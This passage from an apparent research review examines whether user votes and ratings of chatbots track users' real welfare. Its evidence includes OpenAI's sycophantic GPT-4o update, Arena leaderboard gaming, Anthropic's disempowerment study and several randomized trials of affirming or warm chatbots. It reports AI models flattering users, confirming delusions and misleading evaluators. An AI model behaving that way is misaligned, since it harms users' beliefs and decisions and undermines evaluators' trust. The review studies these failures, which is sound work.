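Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on feedback. One method made the models more likely to give answers that had drawn praise and less likely to give answers that had drawn complaints. On a test of harder requests, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on the Arena logs and to 24.3 after training on WildChat. The other model's score barely changed with the Arena logs but improved a lot with WildChat.

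In a second method, a stronger model rewrote the answers that had drawn complaints, and the small models learned from the rewrites. Compared with rewriting from scratch, using the content of WildChat complaints raised scores on short, simple questions but lowered them on the harder requests, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that models trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

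The researchers conclude that feedback is a noisy signal, but some of the noise came from their own tools. Their feedback detector found only about 36% of the messages they had marked by hand as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. GPT-4 also judged the tests, with no way to confirm what the original users had wanted.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges. They planted errors in good answers, then asked models to improve the answers with or without a simulated user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of errors fixed from 43% to 78% for a small model and from 86% to 96% for a large one. Real complaints from chat logs raised it from 26% to 53% for the small model and from 70% to 89% for the large one.

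When only the version written with the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge should always have preferred it. With real complaints, the judge did so in 54% of the small model's cases and only 34% of the large model's. If these figures are right, a developer who tests feedback training with an AI judge may reject real improvements.

The result for planted errors is reliable because the researchers knew what was wrong, but the result for real complaints is much less reliable. Another AI model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its agreement with human checkers was only 0.24 (kappa), compared with 0.81 for planted errors. It also counted a problem as fixed if the new answer did what the user had asked, which favors the version that saw the request. Doing what the user asked is not always an improvement, for example when a user wrongly insists that a letter needs no changes.

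### Public voting sites

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. Visitors choose their own questions, but they come to the site to compare models. Liu and colleagues describe its conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more odd test cases and badly defined tasks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that its voters rewarded agreement with users' invalid moral claims.

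In 2024 the site's operators began to publish rankings adjusted for style. They added terms for length and formatting to the usual formula:

log-odds that A wins = r(A) − r(B) + c × (difference in style)

The fitted value of c measures how much voters favor features such as longer answers, and r compares models as if their answers had the same style. Length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment is useful but rough. Some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needs, and the formula counts that advantage as style. It also corrects only for features that the operators measure.

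In April 2025, Meta showed how far a developer could cater to these votes. It announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had taken second place on the site. But visitors had voted on an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The public version later entered the ranking at about 32nd place. The operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

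*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates scores even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 20 points too high. The study also found that training on data from the site could more than double a model's win rate on a test made from the site's prompts.

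These problems are partly about fair competition, which has little to do with welfare. But the Llama 4 case also shows that votes can rank two versions of one model about thirty places apart because visitors enjoy one version's manner in a brief trial. The site doesn't ask visitors whether anyone would be better off with that version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious version of this problem with ChatGPT, which it described in two reports. On April 24, 2025, it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

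Before the launch, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the model to a small share of users and compared their votes, preferences and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some staff who tried the model by hand said its behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test before the launch measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

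The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI's second report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

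In its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Its second report, on May 2, was more cautious about the cause. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that users' votes had probably amplified the shift and that memory had made it worse in some cases.

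Adding one signal to the reward can change which reply scores higher. Suppose an honest reply to the job applicant scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 3 points lower on votes. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, the flattering reply scores higher overall once votes get more than a quarter of the weight.

OpenAI hasn't published the results of training with and without the votes, so it is uncertain how much the votes contributed to the problem. It is clearer why the A/B test failed. The test relied on votes, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win votes was likely to pass. The people who noticed a problem were staff who talked to the model at length and had firm ideas about how it should behave. By OpenAI's account, the older signal had restrained sycophancy and users' votes had probably encouraged it, so replacing the older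 signal with votes would have made the assistant more sycophantic.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates. These changes are sensible, but its promise to value long-term satisfaction is harder to assess, because a user can stay satisfied for a long time with an assistant that confirms a false belief.

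### Votes on conversations that could mislead people

Anthropic studied a much larger set of votes in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so the study mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects.

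The main sample was 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To study votes, the researchers used a separate sample of 563,612 user-rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up.

| Potential | Example of a severe case | Severe cases, December sample | Thumbs-up rate if moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate with signs that it happened |
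|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only the assistant on moral questions | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

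Severe cases are rare, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Users gave moderate and severe cases more approval than average for all three kinds of potential. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't just that people rate more generously when they talk about relationships than when they debug code. The apparent evidence in the last column that people change their minds once they see the results is partly circular, because the researchers often identified distorted actions by expressions of regret. For example, one user sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me".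 People who say they regret something will naturally rate it lower. Likewise, one sign of distorted beliefs was a grateful remark such as "you've opened my eyes", which tends to go with a thumbs-up.

Still, the top row shows a weakness of votes. A user who comes to believe in a plot against them, and thanks the assistant for revealing it, has no reason to click thumbs-down, so more votes from that user wouldn't correct the error.

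### What the reward model preferred

A company doesn't have to train directly on votes, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations, each ending at a point where the assistant could give a disempowering reply, for instance after a user asks it to confirm a suspicion. They kept the 360 in which a model instructed to give such replies did so most reliably.

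Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and another model judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. The researchers selected the highest-reward reply from a growing number of candidates to simulate increasingly strong training. If the reward model had scored disempowering replies higher, their share among the selected replies would have grown. That share changed little. The reward model therefore did not favor disempowering replies as users' votes did, but training on it would not have removed the problem either.

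The published examples make it less clear that this is a fault. In one, a user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by early afternoon, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but hands the decision back at the end. The study counts the first as disempowering, and the reward model scored it higher (0.84 against −0.14). Many people would also prefer the first reply. The judge was also noisy, and sometimes rated identical advice differently only because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best".

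### The wish to defer, and the limits of transcripts

Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest that their results may reflect a robust human desire to defer. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since patients defer to doctors and children to parents. If the tired user would say the next day that being told to eat was what they needed, then the thumbs-up expressed a considered preference, and an assistant that kept returning the decision to them would have served them worse. The votes fit this reading and the more worrying one equally well, so researchers would have to ask users again later to tell which is right.

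Some of the flagged conversations may also have been good for the users. Other people's thoughts and motives were the most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs. If Claude tells a user that her partner is manipulative, the AI model rating the conversation can't verify it. If the partner is in fact abusive, the user may give a thumbs-up because the conversation helped her leave. The study also can't show how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply, because she never saw one.

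The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a judge who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or other warning signs, such as a user in crisis.

Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues could not determine whether the models, the users or the people who chose to vote had changed. For example, if models fail less often at simple tasks, fewer people may have a reason to complain about code, and personal conversations would then make up a larger share of those rated.

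In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed clear signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had done something they regretted. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because they looked at each conversation in isolation. An applicant who sends her letter on Claude's advice and hears nothing back may never mention it again. If she does, it will probably be in a new chat, while her thumbs-up stays attached to the old one.

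## Trials that measure both what users like and how they fare

To find out how users fare after a conversation, researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, ask how much they like it, and separately check how they are doing. Few trials do all of this, and most that do concern personal advice or companionship.

### What such a trial needs

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot differ from people who don't. Those who confide in one every night may have been lonely beforehand, so comparing them with other users can't show whether the chatbot made them lonelier.

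Researchers also need to measure the outcome separately from approval. If they only ask people whether the assistant helped, they are measuring approval a second time. Better measures include how long a task took and scores on a standard depression questionnaire that doesn't mention the assistant.

Preference labels rank one answer above another, so the most direct way to test them is to compare two versions of an assistant and check whether the one users prefer leaves people better off. A trial that compares AI with no AI doesn't test this, because a product can be useful even if a less popular version would be more useful.

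Data from users of a single version can be misleading, because ratings and outcomes can rise together among those users even when switching to a higher-rated version would make outcomes worse. Suppose half of all job applicants have strong letters. With a candid assistant, these applicants give an average rating of 6 out of 7 and 22% get interviews, while the others give an average of 4 and 8% get interviews. With a flattering assistant, the ratings are 6.5 and 5.5, and the interview rates are 20% and 2%. Under either assistant, the group that gives higher ratings gets more interviews because its letters were better to begin with. Yet switching everyone from the candid assistant to the flattering one would raise the average rating from 5 to 6 and cut the interview rate from 15% to 11%.

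Several of these trials report effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve,

chance that a random person from the higher group outscores one from the lower group = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A d of 0.2 makes this chance 56%, and a d of 0.7 makes it 69%.

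### Affirmation after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, while the others got one that disapproved.

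In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read one affirming or disapproving reply. The quarrels came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants in all three experiments answered on 7-point scales.

| Effect of the affirming version | Real conflicts | Imagined conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.46 | +0.64 and +0.90 |
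| Likelihood of coming back | +0.61 | +0.83 and +0.96 |
| Feeling in the right | +1.03 | +2.07 and +1.55 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −1.34 and −1.04 |

People therefore preferred the version that made them less willing to apologize or change their behavior. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. The effects on judgment were at least a third smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, perhaps because people know much more about their own quarrels and so are harder to sway.

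In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Both groups saw the same AI-written replies. People rated the supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher in quality and trusted them more, but the label had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that people can think less of an adviser without being less influenced by it.

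Whether the affirming version harmed anyone depends on who was at fault. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due. In the real ones, the researchers knew only one side, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The main outcome was also participants' stated intention right after the chat, and the study did not check who later apologized. Much of the benefit of an apology goes to the other person, so even users who really became less willing to apologize may not be worse off.

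The comparison also lacks a neutral chatbot, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people contrite rather than affirmation making them stubborn. An extra experiment with 1,099 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who talked to an affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral one. However, blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right. Cheng and colleagues also found that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, so a neutral reply is hard to define.

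### Three weeks of agreement

The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted longer and included a neutral chatbot. They assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, so that uncritical support could harm them.

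Participants said the affirming chatbot understood them better and was more helpful than the neutral one. They felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. By the end of the trial, they were nearly as willing to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. That gap in willingness was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than in the neutral group (d = 0.19).

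The affirming group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-life social contact, averaging 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). If the groups differed only in their averages, a random member of the affirming group would be more satisfied than a random member of the neutral group 44% of the time, instead of 50%.

That result should carry less weight than the paper's title gives it. Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Three of their four primary outcomes did not differ significantly between the affirming and neutral groups: how well participants felt other people understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, and whether they rated themselves above average. Only the fourth, the preference for advice from the chatbot, differed. The two groups also spent about the same amount of time with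 other people, and their emotional well-being did not differ.

The suggested mechanism is still plausible. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the affirming group the gap was only 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked this narrowing to 41% of the drop in satisfaction. If the mechanism is right, feeling understood by the chatbot makes people approve of it and also makes their friends seem less satisfying by comparison. But the researchers controlled which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt, so something else could have caused both the narrower gap and the drop in satisfaction.

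In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions and chose one to continue with. The affirming version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Besides affirming users, a chatbot can appeal to them by seeking a relationship, for instance by expressing emotions, joking or claiming to have had experiences. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied such chatbots in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They created five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, from very cold to very warm, using a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract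 to weaken it.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 others had a single conversation and completed another survey a month later. Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after each conversation and answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being before and after the month.

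| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points |
| Likable | +5.4 points |
| Helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship later | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

How much users liked a version therefore indicated almost nothing about their health in this trial. A developer who picked the version users liked most would have chosen a moderately warm one, and users would have become more attached to it without any measurable change in their health.

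The timing of the ratings also mattered. In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. Ratings of the warm versions then fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the gap had shrunk to about 4 points by session 20. If both trends continued linearly, the gap would close after about 30 sessions. Preference labels usually come from a first encounter, when this gap is largest.

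Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss either emotional topics or British politics. At first, people found the chatbot more likable and engaging in emotional conversations. After a month, those who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They had also rated the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful on average. The group with worse scores on the health questionnaires therefore gave lower ratings for helpfulness but higher early ratings for likability.

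The paper classified 23.0% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder about conversations ending. This was one of four profiles, defined by whether liking and sadness each rose or fell. If both had risen or fallen at random, about a quarter of people would have fit each profile, so the 23% alone is not alarming. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more fit the dependency profile.

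*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) examined personalization, another feature that developers expect people to like. For five days, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey, and a third's received no information about the user.

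Personalization did not significantly affect how close people felt to the chatbot, or how competent and useful they found it. All three ratings rose in every group, by around 0.15 points a day, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the last. Personalization also had no significant effect on people's confidence in their own abilities or their regret about what they had shared.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rising ratings to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the rise is a trend over time, not a difference between randomized groups. The analysis also covers only people who completed all five sessions, and those who disliked the experience may have dropped out. Participants whose chatbot wasn't personalized, and those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those with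 the survey-based chatbot did not. The researchers suggest that a survey-based chatbot feels less like a friend, though they did not test this.

### Advice that people follow

Following advice is a stronger sign of trust than rating it highly. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

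Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. Even for the most serious problems, 62% followed it. Right after the conversation, the problem group felt slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 on a combined well-being score. By the follow-up, the difference was only 0.02, with plausible values from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better.

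People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who didn't, but this association was, if anything, stronger in the hobby group. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better a few weeks later. The job applicants' ratings had the same problem. A company that looked only at users who had followed its assistant's advice would have found an encouraging correlation.

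The advice in the trial may still have been useful. Everyone talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without a chatbot. Good career advice may also take months to help, and questionnaires about general well-being may miss the effect of a single conversation. The safest conclusion is that people's readiness to act on the advice was poor evidence that they would soon feel better.

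Participants' later assessments were more accurate. At follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether the advice they had followed had made them feel better. The two groups gave similar answers, which matched the lack of a difference in their well-being. These answers were still a form of approval, but participants gave them after seeing some of the results of following the advice.

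### Programmers who thought they were faster

Outcomes are easier to measure in work tasks, where they include time taken and correct code. In 2024, Hussein Mozannar, Valerie Chen and colleagues ran an early test called RealHumanEval, in which 243 programmers solved coding tasks with help from different models. Models with better benchmark scores generally made programmers more productive. But signs of what programmers preferred, such as how often they accepted a model's suggestions, did not track how well they performed with it.

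A better-known trial came from METR, a research organization that tests AI capabilities. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) studied 16 developers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 40%). Afterward, the developers believed AI had shortened their work by 20%. On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developers thought it had taken about 80.

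Developers can approve of an AI tool without believing it makes them faster. They may like it because it makes the work less tiring, and could reasonably accept a small delay in return. But these developers were wrong about a fact that they would presumably use to judge the tool. They were also experts judging their own work, and could compare it, with no deadline, with many similar tasks they had done before, so they had more information than paid raters who judge other people's code.

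The 19% figure is for tools from early 2025 and should not be applied to current ones. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why its results are unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably makes AI look less helpful than it is. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

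These refusals are a strong form of approval. They could mean that the tools now save a lot of time or that developers have become attached to them, but the trial's results can't show which because the people with the strongest preference left. It becomes harder to find people willing to go without a product for a comparison as they come to like it more.

METR's newest design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more on such a task. The pilot doesn't compare either model with working alone, so it can't show whether developers'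 beliefs about AI have become more accurate.

Measuring a developer's own speed can also miss extra work for colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain carried through to the companies' output. After companies adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. The study was not randomized, since companies chose when to adopt. If the finding is right, a programmer who gives an agent's code a thumbs-up may be saving time while making more work for a reviewer.

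In education, the person who enjoys the help also bears any harm from it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which AI gave learners a false sense of competence while weakening their understanding. A student who gets a finished solution has good reason to approve of it that evening but may regret it in the exam. The review also cites evidence that carefully designed AI tools can support learning over time, so the problem is with particular kinds of help.

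### Where approval and benefit agree

In some results, approval and benefit rose together, though only slightly. In the trial of personal advice, participants whose chatbots had access to details about them followed the advice slightly more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%), and those who followed it said it had done them a little more good. Their well-being at follow-up was also slightly higher, by 0.05.

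*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) offers a less direct case. Across two studies, 210 people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, judged replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline. In the first study, raters preferred replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the highest-rated human comments. The gap widened when they ranked the replies by likely long-term benefit, so their general preferences and their predictions of benefit both favored the AI replies.

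The two rankings no longer matched in the second study, where a language model had revised some of the replies. Revised human comments ranked first for overall effectiveness, but revised GPT-4o comments ranked first for long-term benefit. Nobody followed up with the people who had written the posts, so the ratings of long-term benefit are predictions and might be wrong.

Other research has measured benefits directly. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, found the effect its title describes. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gave 3,793 British and American adults four scenarios designed to trigger common errors, such as sticking with a bad plan because of money already spent. Some received AI advice, some received prompts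 to reflect, and others received neither. AI reduced some of these errors, depending on its design and on the error. These benefits alone don't show that approval is a good proxy for welfare, because people might have rated a less useful design just as highly.

The table compares the trials that have both kinds of measure.

| Task and comparison | What people approved of | How they fared | Did approval track benefit? |
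|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing a quarrel, affirming or disapproving chatbot (Cheng and colleagues) | Affirming | Less willing to make amends | No, if amends were due |
| Personal dilemmas for three weeks, affirming or neutral (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Affirming | Slightly less satisfied with social contact, otherwise little change | No |
| Daily chats for a month, warm or cold (Kirk and colleagues) | Warm was more likable, but no more helpful | No difference in health | Helpfulness did, likability didn't |
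| Relationship advice for five days, personalized or not (Akbulut and colleagues) | No clear difference | No difference in confidence or regret | Yes, but neither changed |
| One talk about a problem, with or without personal details (Luettgau and colleagues) | Slightly more with details | Slightly better with details | Yes |
| Coding on familiar projects in early 2025, with or without AI (METR's 2025 trial) | Developers thought AI saved time | Tasks took longer | No |

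Two of the favorable results are weaker than they look because neither measure changed much, and approval could stay flat even if it didn't track welfare. To show that approval is a good proxy, a trial needs versions that differ in how much they benefit people. Among the favorable results, only the trial of personal details had even a small such difference.

The wording of the question seems to matter as well as the task. When users rated how engaging a chatbot was, or how well it understood them, they tended to favor versions that did them no measurable good. Ratings of practical use were a better guide in some trials. In an earlier experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people rated an affirming chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for recognizing their strengths (d = 0.73), but no higher for practical information (d = 0.07). This pattern isn't reliable,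 since affirming versions also got higher general ratings for quality and helpfulness. Praise may influence ratings of the information in an answer less than ratings of whether the answer was good overall.

Approval probably tracks benefit well in many everyday tasks where people can check the result themselves, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. But these trials mostly studied situations where researchers already suspected a conflict between approval and benefit, so they are a poor guide to how often the two conflict across everything people ask an assistant to do.

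### What short trials and averages can hide

None of the personal-advice trials followed people for more than about a month. Effects on friendships or careers could grow, fade or reverse after that. Warm chatbots lost more than half their lead in engagement within 20 sessions, so even approval had not stabilized by the end of follow-up.

The conversations were also somewhat artificial. Researchers paid people to talk, usually chose the topics, and in some trials set a minimum length. Someone who can't leave a dull conversation may rate it differently from someone who chose to start it. But everyone in a trial gives a rating, while thumbs-up rates in product data reflect only the users who vote.

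Participants reported most outcomes themselves. People who enjoy a study may describe their lives more cheerfully, and people who want to seem sensible may say they followed advice when they didn't. A few measures avoid these biases, such as the letters of apology and the developers' working times. Kirk and colleagues also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the month. The 44% who did reported much more sadness about parting than those who didn't.

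An average can also hide harm to a small group. In the month-long trial, the effect of warm chatbots on emotional health plausibly lay between −0.05 and +0.05 standard deviations. If one person in 20 got worse by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations. The trial could therefore barely have distinguished serious harm to 5% of users from no harm.

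Luettgau and colleagues looked for such a group. About 6% to 8% of participants rose above a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, or got reliably worse on the questionnaires used to measure them. The rates were similar whether people had discussed problems or hobbies. These results are reassuring about single conversations in a general population, with an extra filter to block harmful advice. They provide little evidence about people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, and ethics rules make them hard to study in a randomized trial.

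Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects of affirmation were concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. This counts against the idea that only vulnerable users are affected, but effects this small are hard to compare between subgroups.

### Whether training on approval is to blame

The trials are evidence that people can approve of an assistant that does them no good. They don't show whether training on approval made assistants that way, because no trial compared a model trained on approval with one trained on something else. Ibrahim and colleagues gave GPT-4o written instructions to be affirming, and Kirk and colleagues made a model warmer by changing its internal activity.

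The case against training on approval depends on combining these trials with other evidence. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that raters modestly favor answers that match a user's beliefs. Wen and colleagues found that training on human judgments made a model better at misleading its evaluators. OpenAI suspects that users' votes contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. Each step in the argument is plausible, but the evidence comes from different models and different people, and some of the effects are small.

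When people chose among the three chatbots, they picked the affirming one 54.6% of the time. If the other two were about equally popular, people preferred the affirming one to either of them by odds of about 2.4 to 1. In a Bradley–Terry model, those odds correspond to a score gap of 0.88, nearly three times the gap that could turn occasional praise for weak letters into the usual reply. By this rough calculation, a developer who trained heavily on choices like these would get an assistant that almost always affirmed the user. Real training data cover many other topics and include labels from paid raters, so the push toward affirmation would normally be weaker.

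Other causes could produce the same behavior. A model may learn to flatter from the text it was trained to predict, or from instructions to be warm and supportive. Denton and colleagues argue strongly against relying on short-term feedback, but they accept that the behavior it encourages is not the only source of the harms they describe. Kirk and colleagues found that models became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, but developers changed many things in that time besides their use of preference labels.

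To isolate the effect of training, a developer could train two copies of the same model, one on users' immediate votes and the other on judgments that the same users made weeks later. Researchers would then randomly assign each new user to one of the copies and follow the users for several months. The closest existing evidence, OpenAI's A/B test before the GPT-4o update, did not separately measure how users fared.

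## Proposed corrections and how they have performed

Proposed ways to bring labels closer to users' welfare include training on judgments that users make weeks later. Researchers have mostly tested corrections for disagreement between raters, usually on benchmarks. There are more proposals than experiments for dealing with unreliable labels and long-term welfare.

### Checking whether raters have a settled view

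Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building consistency checks into the labeling task. In the cheapest version, raters judge 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In the paper's cost example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, so 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 budget.

Developers can also reword the question for some items. A rater with a settled view should give the same answer to "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Asking whether an answer is "accurate" and then whether it is "accurate and complete" is not a fair check, because the second wording adds a criterion. In the most thorough version, the same raters judge 20–30% of items again after a week or two and are interviewed about how they understood the criteria. This roughly doubles the cost of labeling.

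The corrected loss for randomly flipped labels requires the flip rate, ε, which developers can estimate from repeated items instead of guessing. If flips are independent, a rater makes the same choice twice with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so a self-consistency of 68% implies a flip rate of 20%. This assumes that every rater has a favorite in every pair and slips equally often on all of them, which is only roughly true. The estimate also misses any bias that affects both judgments, such as a liking for long answers.

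Another option is to give inconsistent raters less influence:

total loss = sum over labels of (weight of the label × its ordinary loss)

To set these weights, a developer needs a reliable measure of each rater's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. But with 20 repeats, the estimate for a rater whose true consistency is 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so that rater could easily score 65% or 95%. With the 100 repeats per rater in the cost example, the standard error falls to 4 points. A few repeats per rater are therefore enough to judge a whole dataset but not to decide which raters to exclude.

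Weighting raters by consistency also changes how much each rater's opinion counts. The less consistent raters in PluriHarms rated requests as less harmful, so reducing their weight would make the reward model stricter, whether or not the stricter raters were right. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also pass every consistency check, even if the developer meant something else.

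Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters improves reward models. Some of their other suggestions carry less risk, such as letting raters answer "unsure" and leaving greetings out of the data.

### Recording how raters split

When several people judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority verdict. A soft label keeps the share of raters who chose each answer. If three out of four raters choose answer A, the loss becomes

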